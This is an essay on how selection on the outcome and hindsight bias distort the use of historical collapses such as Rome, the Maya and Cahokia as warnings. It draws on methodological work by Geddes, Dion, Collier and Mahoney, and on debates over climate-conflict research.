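# Selection and Hindsight Bias in Using Historical Collapses as Warnings

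## What a cautionary precedent is, and two ways it can mislead

A cautionary precedent is a past disaster that someone cites as a reason to fear a similar one now. It is usually the fall of a society, such as Rome, the cities of the Classic Maya, the Norse settlements in Greenland or Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The argument is that some people in the past ran into a certain kind of trouble and fell, the modern world has the same kind of trouble, and so it could fall too. *Introducing Collapse*, the opening chapter of the archaeologist Guy Middleton's book *Understanding Collapse*, discusses a typical example from the environmental writer Lester Brown. Brown argued that the Maya cut down too many trees, lost their soil to erosion and ran short of food, and that rising carbon dioxide could now shrink the grain harvest and bring down a global civilisation.

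Edward Gibbon, the English historian of Rome, gave an early example in *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, which he offered for "the instruction of the present age". His memoirs, cited in Ghosh's *Gibbon Observed* (2012), date the essay to before 1774. Gibbon concluded that Europe was safe because few barbarians remained, a dozen kingdoms could not all have a bad ruler at once, and any invader who mastered cannon and fortification would first have to become civilised. Later writers have mostly drawn the opposite lesson. In *Collapse* (2005, revised 2011), Jared Diamond made environmental damage the main theme and wondered whether tourists would one day stare at the rusting hulks of New York's skyscrapers. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp draws on a dataset of more than 300 states over 5,000 years and discusses nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered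 diseases and uncontrolled AI alongside the fallen empires.

### What counts as a collapse

These writers do not all mean the same thing by "collapse". The most cited definition is probably from Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), quoted in *Introducing Collapse*: "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Roman (2023) explains in *Theories and Models* that a complex society usually has social ranks, specialised occupations, an elite that coordinates economic and political life, and enforceable rules.

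| | What a society has to lose | Over what time |
|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Sociopolitical complexity | A few decades at most |
| Diamond | Population, or political, economic or social complexity, or both, over a considerable area | No set speed, but the loss must last |
| Kemp | Government, economy and population together | Fairly fast, and the loss must last |

Each author adds conditions. Tainter requires that a society had maintained its level of complexity, or had been rising towards it, for more than one or two generations, so he excludes Charlemagne's empire as a failed attempt at empire building. He calls slower or milder losses weakness and decline. His definition does not require mass death, though it may follow a collapse. Diamond, whose background is in biology, puts population first. He concedes that the line between decline and collapse is arbitrary, and he excludes the replacement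 of one elite by another and conquest by a close neighbour that leaves the region's total population and complexity unchanged. Kemp has separate names for the failure of a state, the breakdown of an economy and the death of a large part of a population, and uses "societal collapse" only when all three happen together.

The Western Roman Empire is a good test because nearly everyone thinks of it as the standard case. In the fifth century its territory broke up into independent kingdoms, and in 476 the last western emperor lost his throne. Tainter treats it as one of his three main examples, but under his own time limit, a loss that took three centuries would be a "decline". *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay on the website Ecosophia, counts the western decline as 310 years, starting in AD 166. Kemp says the change from one emperor to a patchwork of rival kingdoms took less than a century.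 Whether Rome meets Tainter's definition therefore depends largely on the start date.

The events of 476 count for little by themselves under Diamond's definition, which excludes a mere change of rulers (he also calls the date somewhat arbitrary). Evidence that people or complexity disappeared across a wide area would count. Kemp calls Rome a collapse, and notes that the city itself shrank from about a million inhabitants to 30,000. But he also imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, in a market town with coins, soldiers and spoken Latin. By the age of sixty she would have seen nearly all of it disappear. Over the same years, an aristocrat in southern France would have noticed little except that he paid his taxes to someone else. If government, economy and population all have to fail together, Britain looks like a much better example of collapse than southern France.

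The archaeologist George Cowgill, as Middleton (2012) reports in *Nothing Lasts Forever*, proposed that nobody should call it a collapse when a large empire splits into self-governing parts, because the parts may lose no complexity. The eastern half of the Roman Empire also outlasted the western half by a thousand years. Other scholars prefer the word "transformation", but it has critics too. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins complained that a European research project on the transformation of the Roman world contained no hint of decline, crisis or even an end.

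The definition of collapse matters because a warning can seem alarming under one definition while its evidence fits another. "Every empire falls" is a familiar example. Kemp agrees that every past state has ended, and puts the average lifespan at 326 years, but he adds that most states did not end in societal collapse. The sentence is true of governments, but it does not imply the starvation and empty cities that a reader might picture. Most of the cases people cite would fit a loose definition of societal collapse: a large, fairly rapid and lasting loss of population, political organisation or economic complexity over a wide area. Western Rome qualifies on political grounds alone, so anyone who cites it as a warning of mass death still has to show that many people died.

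### Selection on the outcome

An old illustration of the first error comes from Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a dialogue on whether the gods care about human affairs. Brooks, in *Cicero on the Gods*, dates Cicero's philosophical works to the two years before his death in 43 BC. In the story, Diagoras, a Greek with a reputation as an atheist, was visiting the island of Samothrace. A friend pointed to the many painted tablets of sailors who had prayed in a storm and reached harbour safely, and suggested that these proved the gods took notice. Diagoras asked where he might find the pictures of those who drowned.

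His point holds even if the tablets are all true and every sailor in them prayed and survived. Sailors who prayed and drowned put up no tablets, so the collection would look much the same whether or not prayer worked. To learn anything about prayer's effect, the friend would have needed to know how many sailors prayed and drowned, and how those who did not pray had fared.

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because the result of interest occurred in them. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from seeing only the cases, or the records, that lasted. The two coincide in the Samothrace collection because sailors had to survive to be included. Books about collapse make the opposite selection, including societies that collapsed and leaving out those that survived.

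Suppose that fifty islands lose most of their trees and five of them collapse. A book about those five would describe deforestation in every chapter and make it look fatal, even though the other forty-five islands survived. Islands that kept their forests might even have collapsed just as often, in which case losing the trees made no difference to the outcome. More research on the five islands would not reveal this, however accurate it was.

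Survivorship bias in the stricter sense arises because some people left more lasting records than others. Kemp's example is Ankhtifi, a provincial governor in Egypt around the end of the Old Kingdom, whose tomb inscription describes a hunger so severe that people ate their own children. Archaeologists have found signs of a drought but little evidence of mass starvation, and the tombs of ordinary Egyptians became richer and more common in the same period. Ankhtifi presented himself as the saviour of his region and could afford to have his account carved in stone, while farmers who thought times were good left almost nothing in writing.

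Diamond was aware of the selection problem. He warns in his prologue that generalising from a single society would be dangerous, and he discusses places such as Iceland and the small Pacific island of Tikopia, whose people faced severe environmental problems and are still there. A writer who uses only the Easter Island chapter of his book omits both the warning and these comparisons.

Cicero tells a second story about Diagoras that is perhaps more useful than the first. Diagoras was at sea in a storm, and the frightened passengers said they had brought it on themselves by letting an atheist aboard. He pointed to the other ships struggling on the same course and asked whether they thought each of those was carrying a Diagoras too.

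### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, is the tendency to overrate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Suppose a couple quarrel over the seating plan a week before their wedding and divorce four years later. Their friends remember the quarrel and agree that the signs were there from the start. But the quarrel was a poor guide to whether the marriage would last, and if the couple had stayed together, the same friends would be telling the story as a joke.

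Gibbon called Rome's decline the "natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness" and thought the story of its ruin "simple and obvious". He was surprised instead that the empire had lasted so long. But it lasted for centuries and was immoderately great for much of that time, so its greatness cannot by itself have made the end obvious to people living in the good years.

Readers can easily do the same to Gibbon. He was confident in Europe partly because its armies fought only "temperate and undecisive contests". A modern reader knows that the French Revolution and Napoleon followed, and will be inclined to think he was blind to the danger. He may have been, but that depends on what an informed person could have known in the early 1770s, not on Napoleon's later career.

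Diamond is more careful. He asks why some past societies failed to see the messes they were getting into, which "(one would think in retrospect) must have been obvious". By adding "in retrospect", he warns that the messes may seem obvious only in hindsight. He also says in the same prologue that rapid declines must have come as a shock to the people who lived through them.

Specialists can be misled too. The Western Zhou dynasty in China ended in military defeat in 771 BC, and some accounts describe the preceding century and a half as a long loss of power. Middleton's *Nothing Lasts Forever* compares two historians' views. Li traces the fall to a particular strategy of the last king and says the dynasty might otherwise have survived longer, yet still calls the fall the result of a gradual weakening. Shaughnessy thinks that 771 would have seemed little different from the years around it. Middleton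 worries that scholars who assume a decline must come before a collapse will interpret the evidence to fit, and he points out that supposed signs of decline also appear in societies that did not go on to collapse.

The way people tell stories of collapse probably makes these biases worse. Middleton compares popular accounts to Greek tragedies in which a civilisation is the hero who rises, makes a fatal mistake, and falls. In such a plot, everything before the fall leads up to it, and there is no place for the ordinary business of a society, including the troubles it overcame.

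### Telling the two errors apart

Selection on the outcome affects which cases a writer studies, while hindsight bias affects how the writer interprets them. A writer can commit either error without the other. One could study every state on record, including those that survived, and still describe each failure as something the inhabitants should have foreseen. Another could carefully work out what a landowner in fifth-century Gaul had reason to expect, but have chosen Gaul only because the empire fell.

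For the same reason, the two errors need different remedies. Adding more cases does not correct hindsight bias, and a case may be atypical however carefully it is read. But the errors reinforce each other. If a collection includes only societies that collapsed, every problem in it precedes a collapse, so problems start to look like reliable warning signs and the people who ignored them start to look foolish. A badly chosen and badly read precedent may still point to a real danger, but it is much weaker evidence of that danger than it seems.

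Someone citing a collapse, or judging an argument that cites one, can deal with both errors by working through five steps. The order matters somewhat, because the first step determines how much they have to establish in the others.

1. State the claim. One well-documented case may be enough to show that a thing can happen. It is nowhere near enough to show that it usually does.
2. Ask why the case is famous. The reason may have little to do with how well it fits the present danger.
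3. Find the survivors, that is, the other ships in the same storm.
4. Check the specialist evidence. Middleton once heard a BBC newsreader announce that a moderate drought had caused the Maya collapse, and then looked up the research paper behind the item, which described a complex process that took two centuries.
5. Reconstruct what people could have foreseen, using only what they had in front of them at the time.

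## Stating what the collapse is supposed to show

Lester Brown's account of the Maya, who felled their trees, lost their soil and went hungry, could lead a reader to several conclusions: that a skilled farming people can ruin itself, that erosion is how this happens, that people who clear their forests usually ruin themselves, or that the Maya should have noticed in time. These conclusions need different kinds of evidence, and a writer can easily give evidence for one and conclude another.

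### Four kinds of claim

A possibility claim is a claim that collapse can happen to a certain kind of society. One well-documented case is enough to establish it, because a single example disproves the view that such societies never collapse. The Western Roman Empire, for example, shows that a state with a standing army, written laws and a currency can fall apart. The writer still has to show that the loss was real, that it meets the definition of collapse in use, and that the society was of the kind in question. Even then, the conclusion is modest, because someone can accept every claim about an ancient famine and still believe that artificial fertiliser and world trade keep modern societies safe.

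A mechanism claim is about how collapse happens, and it needs evidence for every step. For Brown's story, a writer would have to show that the Maya cleared the slopes, that the clearing eroded the soil, that the erosion shrank harvests, and that hunger, rather than war or something else, emptied the cities. The dates also have to be in the right order, since erosion that began after people left cannot have driven them out. One case can be enough here too, though it only shows how that society fell and how another might.

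A frequency claim says how often collapse happens, for instance that societies that destroy their forests usually collapse, or are more likely to. To support it, a writer needs a comparison set of all the societies that faced the same pressure, whether or not they collapsed. The base rate is the share of that set that collapsed. A list of collapses can't establish a frequency, however long it is, because it supplies only the numerator. Warnings usually depend on a frequency claim, even when the writer doesn't state one. The writer is asking people to give something up to avoid a danger, and how much is worth giving up depends on how likely the danger is.

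A visibility claim is that people at the time could have seen the collapse coming. It needs evidence from before the collapse about what they knew or could have found out, and evidence that what they saw was a sign of collapse. If the same trouble appeared just as often in societies that survived, the inhabitants had no special reason to be alarmed, even if they all noticed it.

### An invented example

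Suppose historians had found 200 societies that all went through a similar stress, such as several decades of drought, and 20 of them collapsed. Of those 20, 18 had cut down most of their forests. (These numbers are made up.)

We can learn little from those 18 cases until we know how many of the 180 survivors had also deforested, as with the fifty islands in the earlier example. Here are two versions of the history.

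| | Survivors that had deforested | Collapse rate with deforestation | Collapse rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 120 of 180 | 18 of 138 (13%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |
| Version B | 162 of 180 | 18 of 180 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

In version A, societies that cleared their forests collapsed about four times as often as those that kept them. In version B, clearing forests made no difference to the rate of collapse. Yet the 20 collapsed societies are identical in both versions, including their ruins and the pollen in their lake beds.

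The fact that eighteen of the twenty collapsed societies had deforested is consistent with a wider range of risks than these two versions suggest. If none of the 180 survivors had deforested, every society that did so collapsed, and the risk was 100%. If all 180 had, the risk was 18 in 198, or 9%, which is lower than the risk for societies that kept their forests, since there were only two of those and both collapsed.

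A likelihood ratio measures how much a sign should change someone's estimate of the risk of collapse. It is the share of collapsed societies that showed the sign divided by the share of surviving societies that did. In version A, deforestation appears in 18 of 20 collapsed societies (90%) and 120 of 180 survivors (67%), so the ratio is 1.35. In version B, it appears in 90% of both groups, so the ratio is 1.

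To use the ratio, one turns the base rate into odds, multiplies, and turns the result back into a probability. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The base rate is 20 in 200, or 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the odds by 1.35 gives 1.35 to 9, and 1.35 / (1.35 + 9) is 13%, which matches the table. Multiplying by 1 leaves the estimate at 10%.

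In version A, deforestation goes with a fourfold difference in risk, but learning that a society deforested raises the estimate only from 10% to 13%. The estimate changes little because most stressed societies in this version had deforested. Learning that a society kept its forests is more informative. The ratio for that is 10% / 33%, or 0.3, which lowers the estimate to 3%. A writer could therefore truthfully say that deforestation quadruples the risk and that nine-tenths of collapsed societies had deforested, and many readers would guess a danger far above 13%. For deforestation to make collapse as likely as not, the ratio would have to be 9, which means that only 18 of the 180 survivors could have cleared their forests.

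### Geddes's retests

Political scientists who compare countries have long studied events such as revolutions by picking a few cases and looking for what they share. In 1990 Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that this gives a researcher "only half the information needed". The researcher learns what the chosen countries have in common, but not whether the other countries lack it. Geddes tested the arguments of well-regarded studies on wider sets of cases.

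Several scholars had concluded that controlling labour helps growth, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments kept workers under tight control. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, more repression went with faster growth, and differences in repression accounted statistically for 56% of the differences in growth. Across all the developing countries, the figure was 7%, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, because a comparison of only two variables might miss a relationship that appears once other factors are taken into account.

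The East Asian result is a useful warning that choosing cases by region can come close to choosing them by outcome, even though it sounds neutral. Growth in East Asia averaged 5.2% a year over the period, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so picking East Asia was close to picking fast growers. Similarly, a writer who studies only a region known for its ruins comes close to picking societies that collapsed.

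Her best-known retest concerns Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. In Skocpol's account, a military threat from abroad pushes officials to attempt reforms. A dominant class with its own wealth and a share of political power resists the reforms, and the elite splits. Peasants then rebel if they live in close-knit villages free from daily supervision by landlords. Skocpol checked the parts of this argument about class and villages against countries without revolutions, including Prussia and Japan, but she offered no such comparison for the claim that foreign threats help to bring on revolutionary crises.

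Geddes found nine Latin American countries that, in her judgement, had the class structure and villages the theory requires. She then checked whether a revolution followed within twenty years of a lost war. She counted only defeats in which the country was also invaded or lost territory, which is a harsher threat than France faced in the 1780s.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Serious defeat in the previous 20 years | Bolivia in 1952, after a defeat in 1935 | Bolivia (defeats in 1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
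| No such defeat | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All other cases |

When Geddes tested Skocpol's argument, she found seven defeats that led to no revolution, two revolutions that came without a defeat, and only one revolution that followed a defeat. She argued that Skocpol would have reached different conclusions from a broader range of cases. She also said that her own test was not definitive, partly because someone else might measure foreign threat differently.

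The table supports Skocpol more than it appears to, as the political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon pointed out in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004). A revolution followed one of the eight defeats. Sekhon divided the years without a defeat into twenty-year blocks and estimated that revolutions occurred in about 1 in 18 or 1 in 34 of them, depending on which countries he included. Defeat may therefore make revolution more likely, even though revolution usually doesn't follow it. In the terms of the invented example, these figures imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 or 3.5.

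This support is weak because it all comes from Bolivia. If Bolivia's revolution had come four years later, it would have fallen outside the twenty-year window, and the rate after a defeat would have been zero. Sekhon also accepts Geddes's criticism of how Skocpol chose her cases, and he warns that a difference in rates may not be caused by the threat. Weak states may be more likely both to have revolutions and to attract invaders. The same caution applies to version A of the invented example. Societies on poor soil might have had to clear more land and might also have been more fragile, in which case keeping their trees would not have prevented their collapse.

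Another retest concerns the year in which a study ends. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that rival groups in Chile would eventually learn that they gained nothing by pushing up wages and prices, and that inflation would then come under control. His figures ended in 1961, when inflation was 10%, down from 84% in 1955. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that anyone had learned this lesson. A history of collapse that ends when the palaces are empty has a similar weakness. Its author has chosen to stop at the low point, so readers cannot tell whether the loss lasted, as it must to count as a collapse.

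### When the collapsed cases are enough

Douglas Dion, another political scientist, thinks that critics such as Geddes have gone too far. He made his case in a 1998 article, and a Portuguese translation, *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados* (Dion 2011), gives the argument in full. It depends on the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for collapse if no society collapses without it, and sufficient if every society that has it collapses.

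To test whether deforestation is sufficient for collapse, a researcher has to gather societies that deforested and see whether they all fell. A test of whether it is necessary should start with societies that fell and check whether they had all deforested. Survivors are irrelevant to this second test because a necessary condition only makes collapse possible, so a deforested society that survives does not contradict the claim. Selecting cases by their outcome, supposedly an error, is therefore the right method for testing necessity.

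Dion reads the Latin American table this way. If Skocpol meant that foreign threat is necessary for revolution, the revolutions in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 count against her, but the seven defeats that led to no revolution don't. Geddes had conceded that a looser measure of threat might classify those two countries as threatened, but objected that it would also add dozens of threatened countries without revolutions. Those additions would not count against the claim that threat is necessary.

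He also shows that such a test may need only a few cases. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a condition is equally likely to be necessary for collapse or to appear in half of all collapses by coincidence. Finding it in one collapse raises the probability that it is necessary from 50% to 67%, and finding it in five out of five raises that probability to 97%. In general, after *n* cases without an exception, the probability is 1 / (1 + *q*ⁿ), where *q* is the share of collapses in which the condition would appear by coincidence.

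The weak point is *q*. If the condition would be present 90% of the time anyway, Dion's table gives 29 as the number of cases needed for 95% confidence (the formula gives 28). Few writers on collapse have that many good cases, and many of the conditions they mention are extremely common. Probably every society that fell had bad harvests and quarrelling nobles at some point in its last century, and so did most societies that lasted. Survivors are still useful, because estimating *q* usually means looking at societies that did not collapse.

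Dion warns about trivial and spurious conditions. Oxygen is necessary for presidential elections, but that teaches us nothing about politics, and graduation ceremonies precede every presidential election without being necessary for it. He recommends choosing cases that differ in as many other ways as possible and defining the condition precisely, because a researcher with a loose definition of "domestic crisis" can find one anywhere. The researcher must also avoid using the suspected cause to find cases, because nearly all the collapses in a list compiled from books about environmental damage will involve environmental damage.

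Even when the test succeeds, it supports a different kind of conclusion from the one most warnings need. Suppose that in the invented example all 20 collapsed societies had deforested, along with 162 of the 180 survivors. Deforestation now looks necessary for collapse, although with *q* at 90%, even twenty cases out of twenty would raise the probability that it is necessary only to 89%. But the risk of collapse for a society that has deforested is 20 in 182, or 11%, barely above the base rate. The finding suggests that keeping a forest would protect a society that still has one, and a writer may use it to argue for replanting. It gives very little support to the prediction that a country with no trees left is about to collapse.

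### Tracing causes inside one case

Historians and archaeologists can also reply to Geddes that they follow events within a single society, often over centuries, rather than just looking for features that cases share. David Collier and James Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, call this within-case analysis and consider it valuable for studying causes. They cite the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that it increases the number of observations, because a theory about one case has many consequences that a researcher can check. For example, the theory that soil loss starved an island could fail any of these checks: the layers of washed-out soil should be older than the signs of hunger, skeletons from the last generations should show poor nutrition, and people should have left the worst-eroded valleys first.

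This is the right sort of evidence for a claim about mechanism, and it can be strong even if the researcher chose the island because it collapsed. Geddes agrees that studies of selected cases are "ideal for digging into the details" of how something comes about. Her only objection is that they cannot test the theories they suggest.

Collier and Mahoney argue that within-case analysis cannot overcome selection bias. They use an imaginary set of regional governments in which places with more civic engagement are better governed. In the full set, each extra point of engagement goes with an extra 0.77 points of performance. Among only the high-performing governments, the figure falls to 0.18. Many of these governments did well because of something else unusual about them, which hides the effect of engagement. Selection can therefore make a real cause look weak, as well as make a harmless common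 feature look like a cause. Studying the high performers more closely would explain each one better, but they would still not be representative of the full set.

Much the same could happen with collapses. A careful study of the 20 fallen societies might correctly find that an invasion destroyed one and a volcanic eruption another. Collier and Mahoney call the discovery of such extra causes "complexification based on extreme cases". It becomes a mistake when the researcher assumes that the same causes matter across the full range of cases. The bias is a problem even for a scholar who doesn't want to generalise, because comparing the chosen cases with a wider range may be the only way to see how much a common factor contributed to them.

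They are more sympathetic to specialists about how wide the comparison should be. If causes work differently in different settings, a large, mixed set of cases can mislead as badly as a small, biased one, and they think it unrealistic to expect scholars who work closely with a few cases to compare across such settings. Someone studying a small Pacific island could reasonably refuse to compare it with the Roman Empire, but to explain why some islands collapsed, they would still need to compare them with islands that did not.

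A writer with one well-traced collapse can justifiably say "this is how it happened there, and it could happen again in similar conditions". Under Dion's argument, a writer with a fair sample of collapses, and a condition that is not too common, can add that a society without that condition is probably safe. The writer has to count the societies that survived before saying that a society with the condition will probably fall, or even that it is in more danger than its neighbours.

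## Finding out why a case became famous

Before a writer can cite a collapse, the people involved must have left remains or records that lasted, scholars must have found the case practical and interesting to study, and somebody must have seen a lesson in it. None of these conditions depends much on how well the case fits the danger the writer has in mind.

These filters have mostly hidden the collapse of Cahokia, a city of flat-topped earthen mounds in the Mississippi valley. According to Kemp, 10,000 to 15,000 people lived there between 1050 and 1100. The population later halved within fifty years, and a little over a century after that, people had abandoned the city and a region stretching hundreds of kilometres to the south-east. Rome fell less completely, since the city never emptied and the eastern empire carried on. But the Cahokians built in earth and had no writing, and the Native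 Americans of the area have no stories about the city. Rome left marble ruins, a large literature and dozens of later kingdoms that kept its legacy alive. Someone who chose precedents by the completeness of the collapse would pick Cahokia before Rome, yet far fewer people have heard of Cahokia.

### Remains and records that last

Archaeologists find palaces, temples and rich graves most easily. About 90% of people in the Roman Empire at its height farmed in the countryside, but, as Kemp points out, historians know most about a few palaces and city centres. This is a particular problem with collapses, because a family that moves from a city back to the land leaves much fainter traces there. An empty city looks much the same whether its people died or walked away. Scholars therefore find it hard to say how many people died when the Classic Maya cities and the Western Roman Empire fell.

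Historians who connect collapses with climate often rely on written reports of the weather. Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The history of climate and society* that observers had many motives for recording the weather and usually described extremes rather than averages. The reports also tend to have gaps unless an institution archived them, and if that institution closed during a crisis, the gap falls in the years historians most need. Natural records are uneven too. Tree rings give exact years, but most tree-ring records come from the Northern Hemisphere and go back a thousand years or less. Elsewhere, researchers may know the date of a drought only to within decades or centuries, which is too imprecise to show that it came before a political crisis.

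A reader can look for this filter by comparing where the evidence comes from with where people lived. If archaeologists dug the temples but not the farms, or surveyed the abandoned valley but not the next one along, they would have missed anyone who moved. A reader can also ask whether the written records stop because the population fell or because the scribes lost their jobs.

### Elite authors

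Before the printing press, most people who wrote things down worked for rulers or rich families. Kemp calls the result the "1 per cent view of history", and his main examples come from the end of Egypt's Old Kingdom, more than 4,000 years ago. Ankhtifi, the governor whose tomb inscription describes people eating their own children, may well have gained from the disorder, because provincial governors took over powers the pharaoh had lost.

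Kemp's other example is the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, a collection of poems that he dates to decades later. It belongs to what historians call lamentation literature, in which an author mourns a fallen state and lists the evils that followed. The poet mentions war and starvation, but he is much more upset that the poor have risen above their station. He complains that noble ladies are on rafts, that the grain of Egypt has become common property, and that a man who could not make himself a coffin now owns a tomb.

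The graves of ordinary Egyptians support that last complaint. Commoners began to use grave goods and protective symbols that only the elite had used before, which Egyptologists call a "democratization of religion". So the poet and the archaeologists agree about part of what happened and mainly disagree about whether it was a disaster.

A weakness in Kemp's argument is that he distrusts these authors when they describe starvation but believes the poet when he describes poor people doing well. That is reasonable where the graves support the poet, but graves are a selective record too. Archaeologists can see a family that paid for a better tomb but may never find one that starved and buried its dead with nothing. It seems safe to conclude that some commoners gained from the collapse and that Ankhtifi's inscription is a poor guide to how many people went hungry.

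A reader can test an elite account by asking what its author stood to gain or lose, and by looking for evidence the author did not control, such as ordinary houses and skeletons. For a modern collapse, that evidence may include statistics. Somalia, a standard example of a failed state, lost its central government in 1991. Kemp reports that a decade later deaths of mothers in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%, and that most indicators had improved even relative to Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia. School enrolment and adult literacy got worse. These figures show that the fate of a government can be a bad measure of how its people fared. They do not show that the collapse was harmless, because comparing two dates ten years apart leaves out what happened in between, including the famine of 1992.

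In *The Social Burden of Resilience*, Izdebski, Mordechai and White (2018) studied how the sixth-century Roman, tenth-century Byzantine and sixteenth-century Ottoman empires coped with environmental shocks. They found that the measures that made each state more resilient put uneven burdens on groups lower down the social order. A historian who used only the state's records might count all three survivals as successes without noticing these burdens.

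### Cases that are easy to study

The streetlight effect means studying the cases that are easiest to study instead of those most relevant to the question. The name comes from a joke about a drunk who drops his keys in the dark and looks for them under a street lamp because he can see better there. Some of the best measurements come from related research on whether climate change makes violent conflict more likely.

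In 2018 Courtland Adams and three colleagues counted how often journal articles on climate and conflict mentioned each country. With other factors held constant, the articles mentioned countries with more than 1,000 battle deaths almost three times as often as the rest. Kenya and Sudan had the most mentions, with eleven each. The team also checked the ten countries most exposed to climate change on one index and the ten most at risk on another. The articles left out eleven of those twenty, including Haiti, the Philippines and Yemen. Researchers had written a great deal about whether drought helped to start Syria's civil war, but very little about Jordan and Lebanon, which had the same drought and no large-scale violence.

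The study annoyed some researchers in the field it described. Hsiang (2018), in *Comment in Nature*, reproduces a letter in which he and Marshall Burke said that the analysis provided "no evidence for biased results". In response to an editorial's concern about stigmatising violent regions, they argued that by the same logic nobody should study why some people have a high risk of cancer. That is a fair answer to the concern about stigma, but cancer researchers also need to study healthy people. Hendrix, who had peer-reviewed the study, makes a similar point in *The Sophomore Curse*, where he compares looking for conflict only where it occurs to studying influenza only in people who have it.

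Levy (2018) made a more serious objection in *Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate-conflict claims*. He accepted that the choice of countries was somewhat biased, but denied that this made the link between climate and conflict look too strong. He argued that anyone who assumes a fairer sample would show a weaker link has assumed the conclusion. It might show a stronger one, as in Collier and Mahoney's example of the regional governments, where selection hid most of a real effect. Levy also complained that counting mentions ignores what the articles found. Adams's team had cited two studies as examples of choosing cases by conflict, but one found no evidence that climate affected land disputes in Mali, and the other concluded that people had exaggerated climate's role in the Middle East.

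Levy seems right that a count of mentions cannot show the direction of an error, or even whether there is one. The count is a reason to be less certain about the strength of the climate–conflict link, rather than to revise it downwards. Ide, Barnett and colleagues (2018) answered him in the same issue of the journal, in *Reply to ‘Sampling bias does not exaggerate climate–conflict claims’*. In *Reassessing Sampling Bias in Climate-Conflict Research*, Hendrix and Poinsatte (2019) repeated the exercise with a broader measure of scholarly attention, and some of the original findings changed.

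| | Adams and colleagues | Hendrix and Poinsatte |
|---|---|---|
| How they measured attention | Articles in the Scopus database, 1990–2017 | Google Scholar searches of leading journals in the field |
| Did countries with more fighting get more attention? | Yes | Weaker evidence that they did |
| Did countries under more climate stress get more attention? | No, and on one measure they got less | Yes |
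| Did countries that are convenient to study get more attention? | Yes, especially former British colonies | Yes, and the effect was stronger |

Only the streetlight effect was clear in both. Hendrix and Poinsatte found that countries of general interest also got more attention, and they measured general interest partly by the number of UNESCO World Heritage Sites. Hendrix thinks researchers simply prefer to work where they speak the language, the government leaves them alone and they are unlikely to get hurt. He considers selection on conflict the least damaging of the 2018 findings. The large statistical studies, he argues, also include peaceful observations from the same countries and regions, though this defence doesn't apply to a writer who cites only Syria.

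Nobody seems to have made an equally careful count for historical collapses, but the pattern is probably similar. According to *Climate, peace, and conflict—past and present*, a 2025 review, most case studies that historians have written about climate and past conflicts concern early modern Europe and East Asia, where written records are plentiful. Research on past environmental crises also "typically converges on a few well-known cases", according to *Navigating polycrisis* (2023).

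One way to check for the streetlight effect is to ask what a researcher would need in order to study a neighboring society. If the research would require a language few scholars read, or a permit from a hostile government, the lack of books about that society is not evidence of how it fared.

### Scholars' interest in disaster

Even where good records exist, scholars may prefer to write about catastrophes. In 2021 the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot and a large team published a paper in *Nature* on how societies responded to past climate changes. According to the environmental news site Grist, they reviewed 168 studies from the previous twenty years on Europe in the Little Ice Age, a period of moderate cooling from roughly the fourteenth century to the nineteenth. Of these studies, 77% emphasised catastrophe and 10% emphasised resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb a shock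 and reorganise without losing its core institutions or identity.

These percentages describe studies rather than societies, and unbiased scholars would have produced much the same figures if the cold really had ruined most of Europe. Degroot argues that people are more curious about why disasters happened than about disasters that didn't happen, so a whole field can end up focused on disaster without anyone intending it. His co-author Kevin Anchukaitis makes a similar complaint in the University of Arizona's *Positive Societal Response to Past Climate Variability Sets an Example for Today*, and wants researchers to study the full range of responses.

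Degroot's own career gives this explanation some support. In *Little Ice Age Lessons*, he recalls starting his doctorate expecting that the Dutch Republic had shared in the famines and political crises of the period. He began with Dutch ships' logbooks because other scholars had already digitised them and he could read them before he was able to travel. In this case, the convenient source led him away from disaster and towards daily life at sea, where the effects of the cold were more mixed. Shortly before he finished his doctorate, an important book in the field listed the Dutch among the societies in crisis.

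He also describes how a finding of "no effect" can be left out of a paper. His team compared temperature and rainfall with the prices of staple crops in China, India and several parts of Europe. They found no correlation between temperature and prices, from year to year or over decades, and unusual rainfall went with higher prices only in a few extreme years. Colleagues warned that prices may not reflect harvests, and that growing trade between regions may have softened the effect of bad harvests. When space ran short, the team cut the analysis. They had sensible reasons, but readers of the published paper would not know that the team had looked for this link and failed to find it.

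The *Nature* paper has a selection problem too. Degroot openly explains that he set out to collect examples of resilience because he worried that his students were picking up "Doomism", the belief that climate change will inevitably bring humanity down. He looked mainly in the regions that other historians had most often linked to disaster. This was a good way to show that societies could cope even there, but because he chose societies that had coped, his examples cannot show that most did. One of the paper's reviewers also asked for a proper definition of resilience. As Degroot notes, some recent definitions are so broad that a society could collapse and still count as resilient.

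A reader can detect this filter by searching for the pressure instead of the outcome. In the Maya case, searching for the dates of the drought and the names of neighbouring regions is more likely to turn up places where little happened than searching for "Maya collapse". Readers can also check how the editors of any collection, including a hopeful one, chose their cases.

### Choosing among historians' accounts

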